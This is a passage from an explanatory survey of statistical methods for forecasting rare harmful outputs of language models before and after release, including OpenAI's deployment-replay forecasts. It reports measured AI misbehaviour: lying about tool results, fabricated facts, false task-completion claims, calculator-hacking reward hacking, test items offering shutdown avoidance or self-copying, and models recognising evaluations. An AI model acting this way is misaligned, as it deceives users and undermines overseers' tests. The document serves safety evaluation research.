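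Yang and colleagues' own method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event and uses the copy as the unsafe version. They tested it on two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their main test, it needed over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even counting the training. For more common events, the training took more computing than it saved. In a test with three-word sequences, the method needed less computing than direct sampling only for events rarer than a threshold somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. The researchers mostly tested harmless events, such as a given word appearing, because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately. It is still unknown whether the method would save as much computing for harmful answers, which a grader has to judge.

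Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, avoid likelihood ratios. They blend a model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises, so they extend the line to estimate the rate for the unblended original. In a test on Qwen 3 4B, they took requests that had drawn no compliance in 100 tries and predicted which would draw some in 100,000. Their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it beat importance sampling. However, the test measures how well the method sorts requests into two groups, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately. Their version of importance sampling also lacked the tuning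 that Angell and colleagues had used. They acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. The original model starts many answers, and the method pauses them at intervals. It copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts how much each answer counts so that the estimate stays correct on average. With 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimate was 14%, 16% and 26% off in three categories of harmful request, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method.

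This apparently clear win is weak evidence about the rare cases for which people need these methods, because the harmful answers in this test were not very rare, at 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Direct sampling with the same budget and the same five repeats would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%, which is about as good as the new method or better.

Liu and colleagues make a stronger case about what happens when the definition of harm changes. An unsafe version of a model built for one kind of harm may almost never produce another kind, so its samples are of little use once the policy widens. In a test on a small story-writing model, they widened the definition after sampling and reused the old samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, while the best versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2%. Operators often revise their content policies,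 so reusing samples could save a lot of repeated testing.

### Long answers and closed models

Nobody has yet shown that these estimates work for harmful answers from the largest commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested small open models that don't reason before they answer, and only on single-turn requests. Yang and colleagues' longest answers were 50 tokens. Length alone could make the estimates inaccurate, because the likelihood ratio is a product over all the tokens. If the two versions of a model give each token probabilities that differ by 2%, always in the same direction, the ratio after 500 tokens is off by a factor of about 20,000.

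Importance sampling of this kind also requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to build the unsafe version and compute the ratios. Developers could do this before a release because they have their own models' weights, but outside testers usually don't have access to them. Liu and colleagues' method can work from the grader's scores alone, but in their tests this made it less accurate.

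Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often each model they tested would produce an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power but breaks no content policy. Their method needed only the models' answers, so they could include two closed commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used a mathematical formula to generate requests as strings of tokens, unlike anything a user would normally type, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

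## Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

People will send a deployed model millions of requests that the developer never tested. Because there are so many more of these requests, the riskiest will probably be riskier than anything in the evaluation set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to estimate how much riskier. The team, mostly at Anthropic, used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones among up to a thousand times as many requests.

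The method can work even when the test produces no harmful answers. If a model is given 1,000 requests once each and refuses them all, the results look identical. But the chance of a harmful answer may be one in 10,000 for one request and one in a trillion for another, and the spread of these probabilities gives some indication of the probabilities in a larger set of requests.

### From a thousand requests to a hundred thousand

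The forecast takes five steps, in which "log" means the natural logarithm:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher score means a riskier request. For example, a p of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, and a p of 0.5 gives 0.37. Probabilities stop at 1 but scores can rise without limit, so a line through the scores never leads to an impossible probability.
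3. Rank the scores and work out how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest score represents roughly one request in 1,000, the second highest one in 500 and the tenth highest one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line. If Q(n) is the score that one request in n exceeds, then S = 1/n at that score, and solving for Q(n) gives

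Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The corresponding probability is p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed, which is a slip.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the 1-in-100 request has a p of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the 1-in-1,000 request has a p of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Making the request ten times rarer divided the exponent by 1.5. On a straight line, every further factor of ten divides it by 1.5 again.

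| Rarity of the request | Exponent of p | p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −6 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.78 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 0.065 | forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But among 100,000 requests, the one most likely to draw a harmful answer is forecast to do so about once in 60 tries.

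The example also shows that such a forecast can be fragile. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 requests cover only one factor of ten in rarity, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and a forecast for 100,000 requests extends the line over two more factors of ten. If p for the 1-in-1,000 request had been about a third as large, at 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast would have fallen from 0.017 to 0.003. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but it still depends on which requests happened to be in the test.

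### Why the highest scores might form a line

The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Its central theorem is that, for a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of only three general shapes, much as the sum of many draws tends towards a bell curve.

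One of the three shapes is the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, each fixed increase in score makes a request rarer by the same factor. If a score of −2.2 is ten times as rare as a score of −2.6, then a score of −1.8 is ten times as rare as a score of −2.2. Plotting the score against the logarithm of rarity therefore gives a straight line.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three shapes a language model's scores will follow. Jones and colleagues argued for the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws for training, in which a model's loss falls as a power of the computing power used. Like training, picking the riskiest of n requests is a kind of optimisation, and −log p is the model's loss on the harmful answer, so they expected −log p for the riskiest request to fall as a power of n. It does in the worked example, shrinking by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in n.

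This is a reason to try a line, but it doesn't prove that one will fit. The theorem describes the limit of very large samples, and a test of 1,000 requests may be far from that limit. The maxima of a bell curve approach the Gumbel shape, for example, but its tail still bends on such a plot. When Jones and colleagues plotted scores from sampled answers, many of the tails were roughly straight, but some weren't.

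### Three measures of risk in deployment

Jones and colleagues used the line to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n requests. They forecast it as the probability at Q(n), which is 0.017 for 100,000 requests in the worked example.

The behaviour frequency is the share of requests that routinely draw harmful answers, meaning that their elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the developer starts from the threshold and uses the line to find how rare a request must be to reach it. With a threshold of 10%, the line in the example gives a frequency of about one request in 2.6 million.

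The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if people send each of the n requests once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For the 100,000 requests in the example, the aggregate risk is about 10%. This is several times the risk from the riskiest request alone, because many slightly less risky requests add to it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the aggregate risk was sometimes high even though no single request had a high probability of producing the harmful behaviour.

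The right measure depends on the harm. A developer needs the aggregate risk for weapon instructions, because a single answer could cause a disaster. The behaviour frequency is more useful for finding requests that anyone could reuse.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful to write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They threw out requests that already contained the key word of the answer, then measured the risk from the rest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to refuse.

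Sampling enough answers to tens of thousands of requests would have taken far too much computation. Instead, the researchers wrote one short sentence with a key fact about each substance and computed the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They could then forecast the worst-query risk from a few hundred requests and check the forecast against the true value for the full set.

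A simpler forecast, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

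Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of those misses may not matter in practice, because the probability of one exact sentence is often tiny, and nobody needs to know whether it is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹⁶.

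The direction of the error matters more, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk.

Jones and colleagues measured the behaviour frequency as the probability of a key word within the sentence, which is higher than the probability of the whole sentence. They made forecasts only when requests above the threshold were so rare that the test set was not expected to contain one. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets roughly halved the error, which suggests that much of it came from which requests happened to be in each set. A developer with only one test set can't do this averaging.

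The exact sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that was closer to real use. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that the worst request in the test would also be the worst in deployment. In some cases, a deployment request had more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer although no test request did. The forecasts predicted 75% of these cases. Checking for a key word is still crude, since a refusal that mentions it would count as harmful.

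A further experiment tested for misbehaviour that nobody had asked for. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model for its own product, covering fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They aimed to forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option under any system prompt.

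Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports an average error of 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the simpler method. These averages include questions on which the model had already chosen the bad option during the test, which left little to forecast. On the other questions, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the line's advantage was much smaller. When Jones and colleagues combined questions in groups of ten, the two methods did about equally well. They also warned that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

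One immediate use for the forecasts is in automated red-teaming, where a developer with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many attacks or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. Using the forecasts to choose between them was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

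All these forecasts were for at most 500,000 requests, because checking one for a billion would mean measuring a billion elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues expected the method to work for such deployments with only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion extends the line over six factors of ten, twice as many as in their longest test. Any bend in the tail beyond the tested range would make the forecast wrong, and the test would not reveal it.

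### Forecasting by counting

Angell and colleagues made a forecast for unseen requests that needs no line. Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n new requests come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

F(τ), the fraction of requests with an elicitation probability above τ, was estimated by counting such requests in the evaluation set. For example, if 1% of the test requests have an elicitation probability above 10%, then 300 new requests have about a 95% chance of including at least one above 10%.

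To check the method, they used a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests to forecast the worst risk in the remaining 70%. The forecasts were close to the actual values at several thresholds. Their inputs were also better than those of Jones and colleagues, because importance sampling gave them the probability of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence.

But this was a much easier test. The deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set. Each original request had 25 paraphrases, so a random split almost certainly put some paraphrases of every request into the evaluation set. The result therefore shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but not how well it would do on new requests.

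Counting also provides no information about risks above the highest one in the test. If no test request exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1, and the forecast is a zero chance of exceeding τ however many requests people send. To forecast more severe failures, a developer has to assume something about the shape of the tail, as Jones and colleagues did. A developer could combine the two methods, using importance sampling to estimate the probabilities and the line to extrapolate from them.

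### When the test lacks a rare kind of request

Both methods can fail if the riskiest requests in deployment are of a kind the test doesn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) showed in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this can happen even when the test is a random sample of real use.

Suppose one request in 10,000 belongs to a rare and especially risky kind. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line fitted to its scores describes only the common requests, and the forecast may be far too low. If the scores of common requests carry little information about the rare ones, no other way of extrapolating from the same test will do better.

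Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into three main parts:

forecast − actual ≈ T + C − G

T, the rank term, is the error due to chance. The highest score in a test of 1,000 requests represents a 1-in-1,000 request only on average, and in any one test it may be a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 request. Apart from its scale, this error has the same distribution for every model. With the usual way of assigning rarities, it tends to make the forecast too high. If the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the worst request expected from a deployment 4.6 times larger than the actual one. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

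The curvature term C depends on how the tail bends. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as requests get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

G, the occupancy term, is the effect of a rare kind of request that appears in deployment but not in the test. It can only lower the forecast.

A test on real requests used 85,601 messages that people had sent to a chatbot, all labelled toxic in the public WildChat dataset. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The test covered eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, fitting the line to random sets of 44 messages and forecasting the highest risk in larger sets. For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where the forecast was furthest below the true risk, the true risk was 5 to 246 times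 the forecast, depending on the model. This ratio did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

This is good evidence that the forecast can fail on natural requests, but the factors of 5 to 246 come from the least favourable deployment size for each model. A test of 44 messages is also very small, and larger tests give different results. A separate analysis of one of the models used a similar measure of offensive openings and made forecasts for ten times as many messages as were in the test. The average forecast was too low from a test of 1,000 messages, slightly too high from 5,000 and clearly too high from 25,000. Forecasts for most of the other properties examined, such as the toxicity of a conversation's text, were also too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum think this happened because those scores have a maximum, which the line exceeds.

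The size and sign of the forecast's error depend on the model, the behaviour and the size of the test, so a developer can't correct the forecast by always adding a margin in one direction. Checking the error takes the large set of measurements that the forecast was meant to replace.

### Training the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum keep the simple forecast and change the model so that the forecast works. At each training step, they randomly split a large collection of requests into a small set, which represents the test, and a large set, which represents deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast's squared error.

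Without safeguards, this training could make a forecast accurate by making the model more dangerous. In one run that had no safeguards and also kept the split fixed, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the forbidden behaviour rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers' main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a request's risk score.

The training method was tested in two artificial settings. In the first, a small language model was instructed never to reveal a password, then given various requests designed to extract it. Using dangerous substances instead of a password could have meant releasing material that would help an attacker. About 0.3% of the requests were much stronger attacks than the rest, so a test of 44 requests usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The method reduced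 the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to keep the password secret reduced it by a factor of less than six.

The second setting was a simple grid on which a program had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were filled with traps. The new training method cut the squared error 14-fold, while ordinary training for a better score cut it 15-fold. The new method did better only after the researchers added a correction based on past forecasts to both, which brought the reductions to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training. Because these are squared errors, a 14-fold cut means that typical errors shrank by a factor of about 4, and a 60-fold cut means a factor of about 8.

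Some of the improvement came from lowering the riskiest scores, which can also squeeze them closer together. Scores that vary less are easier to forecast even if they don't lie on a line. In the password game, the training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. When Schwarzer and Niekum discounted the squeezing in a later version of the game, the forecast was worse for the trained model than for the original, though they caution that there is more than one way to make this adjustment. The squeezing is hardly a defect, since the model did become safer, but it means that the gain came largely from lower risk rather than from a straighter tail.

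On the toxic WildChat messages, the first attempts at training left the models replying to ordinary requests mostly with asterisks, so the researchers didn't count the improved forecasts as a success. A gentler version of the training, which limits how far the scores can move, cut the squared error on these messages by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of messages that the model hadn't trained on, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary requests normally. This gain remained after the adjustment for squeezing.

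A model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered its score and still leaked the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, it leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. After training, it leaked the password in none.

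A practical drawback is that the training requires risk scores for a deployment-sized collection of requests, and a developer who has those could simply look up the highest. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be worthwhile when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests, for instance for each new group of requests after release. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. They tested them only on the kinds of request that the training had covered, so their results don't show that the training would help with a kind of failure nobody had thought to include.

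### Attackers who adapt

Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers wrote every request without seeing any replies. Real attackers read refusals, change their approach and copy what has worked for others, so their requests are neither independent of one another nor typical of earlier ones.

In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 requests has a 1.7% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and sending all 100,000 once would produce about 0.1 harmful answers on average. If someone posts that request online and 10,000 people try it, they will get about 170 harmful answers. The forecast of harm would then be more than 1,000 times too low, even if the forecast of the request's elicitation probability were exactly right, because the request is no longer rare.

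Attackers can also repeat a request until it works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a method for using a few attempts to predict success over many, and reports that the attack that works best on the first try is not always the best over many tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that an extrapolation of this type failed on its data because some harmful behaviours appeared on nearly every attempt and others only rarely, and a single smooth distribution could not fit that pattern.

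Schwarzer and Niekum worked out when a developer can correct a forecast for a difference between test and deployment. If the developer knows that requests above any high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, they can compensate by making the forecast for ten times as many requests. In the worked example, this would raise the forecast for 100,000 requests from 0.017 to 0.065. However, nobody knows the right multiple when attackers adapt.

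A test that resembles real use overall can still fail to predict the worst cases in a large deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two collections of requests can be almost identical by standard statistical measures, yet their worst cases can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. This is because a few very dangerous requests determine the worst case while barely changing the average.

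Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release. A developer who tracks the highest elicitation probability among incoming requests can refit the line as new data arrive and estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. They also suggest drawing the requests for pre-release tests from past use or a small trial, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this with past conversations. This makes the test more like ordinary use, but past conversations can't include attacks that people will develop only after they can practise on the new model.

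## Replaying real conversations to forecast a new model's failures

A company that runs a popular chatbot has a large record of what people ask it. In a deployment simulation, the company has an unreleased model answer a random sample of messages from that record and counts how many answers break its rules. Because the sample reflects ordinary use, the count gives a direct forecast of prevalence (the share of all answers in real use that are harmful), which red-teaming can't measure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) set out the method and tested it on OpenAI's own releases.

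### The five steps

1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in a copy of the product that is as realistic as the developer can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
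4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind and records how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders judge real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the real rates with the forecast.

If the new model answers 200,000 past messages and the grader flags 20 of the answers as harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Even if the replay is perfect, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 15 per 100,000, because the forecast is based on only 20 flagged answers.

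The replay covers one answer per conversation. It doesn't show how the user would have reacted to it, and the earlier answers come from the old model. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

The fifth step checks the forecast but not the grader. If a grader misses half of all harassing answers, it will probably miss about half both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both about half the true rate. Some graders also depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. For example, a "fabricated fact" is a claim the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't.

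### Four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying details. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers forecast the behaviour of each of the last three by replaying conversations with the model before it.

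The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the results of a web search. A GPT-5 model did the grading.

The sample excludes conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and anyone who has opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime may be more likely than most people to opt out or use a temporary chat, so the true rates across ChatGPT could be higher.

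The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, filing their forecasts and statistical tests before seeing the results. They filed one set of forecasts before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed a second set after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The simulation had two rivals. One was the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The other used Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult tests in OpenAI's system cards that consists of real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. To turn the scores into rates for ordinary use, the researchers took each category and fitted the line

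log(real rate) = α · log(test failure rate) + β

to the three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's real rate. This made for a weak rival, because a line with two adjustable numbers will follow the noise in three data points closely. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, for example, and the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 answers. The real rate was 11.4.

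### Forecasts and real rates

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
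| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The best result was for lying about tools, where the model misstates what a tool such as web search returned. The rate of this behaviour tripled with GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. However, eight of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content from GPT-5.4 were too low, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

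The simulation also predicted well whether a large change would be a rise or a fall. In the nine categories that the difficult prompts cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, all about extremism, where no model had failed any test and so the scores stayed the same. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation had no advantage in the 14 cases with smaller changes, where it was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

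The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates, across 60 forecasts. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories alone, the simulation's correlation works out at about 0.88, compared with about 0.87 from reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

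### The test the simulation failed

In the main preregistered test, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing changes. The test scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the number of cases the graders later found, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation scored better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, above the usual 0.05 threshold for support.

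Common behaviours dominate this kind of average, so the test depended mostly on a few frequent forms of deception and hardly at all on rarer content such as extremism. The simulation predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became somewhat more common. Without this category, the simulation would have had the better average. But it predicted lying about tools well, which helped its average almost as much as fabricated facts hurt it.

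The researchers offer two explanations. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a no-change forecast hard to beat. The simulation also has a built-in bias that matters most when the real rate barely changes. It came closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

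That comparison is partly circular, since a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong about categories that changed a lot, and a developer can't know beforehand which ones those will be. But a no-change forecast can never serve as a warning, while the simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. The same set of results was falsely reassuring about fabricated facts, and a developer reading it before the release would have had no obvious way to tell whether to trust the warning or the reassurance.

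The evidence that the simulation forecasts better than the difficult prompts is also tentative. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts filed before the release and 0.006 with the improved forecasts. The researchers then found a programming error that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, with the simulation ahead in 6 of 9 categories. Because they made this correction after seeing the real rates, they don't treat the result as confirmation. The forecasts they had finished before the release did not clearly beat either rival method.

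### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. OpenAI describes this as reward hacking, meaning the model learned to exploit a flaw in how its training scored it. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

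Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence so far that the audit in the third step can find something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT that the researchers knew of across these releases. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect, their automated audit found it. This is encouraging, since the older model's conversations didn't have to contain the behaviour for the replay to bring it out. But calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, so finding it doesn't show much about how well the audit would detect a rarer or subtler behaviour.

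After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They concluded that any new kind they had missed occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 answers. A behaviour that frequent would appear 20 times on average in this sample, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any new behaviour with at least 10 cases, which nobody has tested properly.

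### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because people's requests have changed since the old conversations. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations with its own users. Because the requests were the same, any difference from the real failure rates, beyond chance, had to come from the replay. They then measured the effect of changed requests by comparing these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

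The replay caused more of the error, especially in the worst forecasts. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect that the software they used to generate the answers differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this. This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can fix its own software but can't control what people ask.

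Changes in users' requests may matter more at other times. All four models belong to one series and came out within about seven months. The researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. The rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may reflect OpenAI's updates to a model's standing instructions. The researchers drew their conversations from a long period and now think the most recent weeks would have been a better choice.

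### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them and then misbehave in deployment. The usual safety tests are easy to spot because many look like exam questions or ask for a program in a file with a telltale name.

The researchers showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100% of transcripts across six groups of traditional tests. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

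The model's reasoning in replayed conversations also resembled its reasoning in real ones. GPT-5.2 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, but in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, occurred in 62% of the test runs, 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones.

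These figures support the claim that replayed chats look real, but GPT-5.2 was replaying conversations with its own users, so it had written the earlier answers itself. In an actual forecast, a new model continues a conversation whose earlier answers came from an older model, and a capable model might detect the difference in style.

### Simulating tools

Chats are easier to replay than agent tasks. Models increasingly work as agents, which run programs, edit files and send requests over the internet, and a single task can involve hundreds of these actions. To replay a task faithfully, a developer would need to restore the files and websites to their state at the time. The developer also can't run an untested model on live systems, because the model could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict.

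OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools. When the new model issues a command, the second model makes up a plausible response. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to identify the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. With all of these, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

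This shows that the simulated tasks can look realistic to another model. The later evidence is less reassuring about whether they look realistic to the model performing them.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has started to publish such forecasts when it releases a model. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), it estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 of the model's answers would break its harassment policy, before any filters. It called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. It also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had led the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none.

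By July, OpenAI had more confidence in the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content about as often as GPT-5.5 on average. The company expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and harmful responses on mental health to fall by about 40%. It also forecast about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task, and the simulation showed no calculator hacking.

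OpenAI got these percentages by replaying the same conversations with both models and comparing the results, so that any bias affecting both equally would cancel out. Its test for deciding which changes were real was lenient. About one in ten unchanged categories would be expected to pass it, so one or two of the announced changes may be due to chance. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour. Several errors in the second group were too large to be noise.

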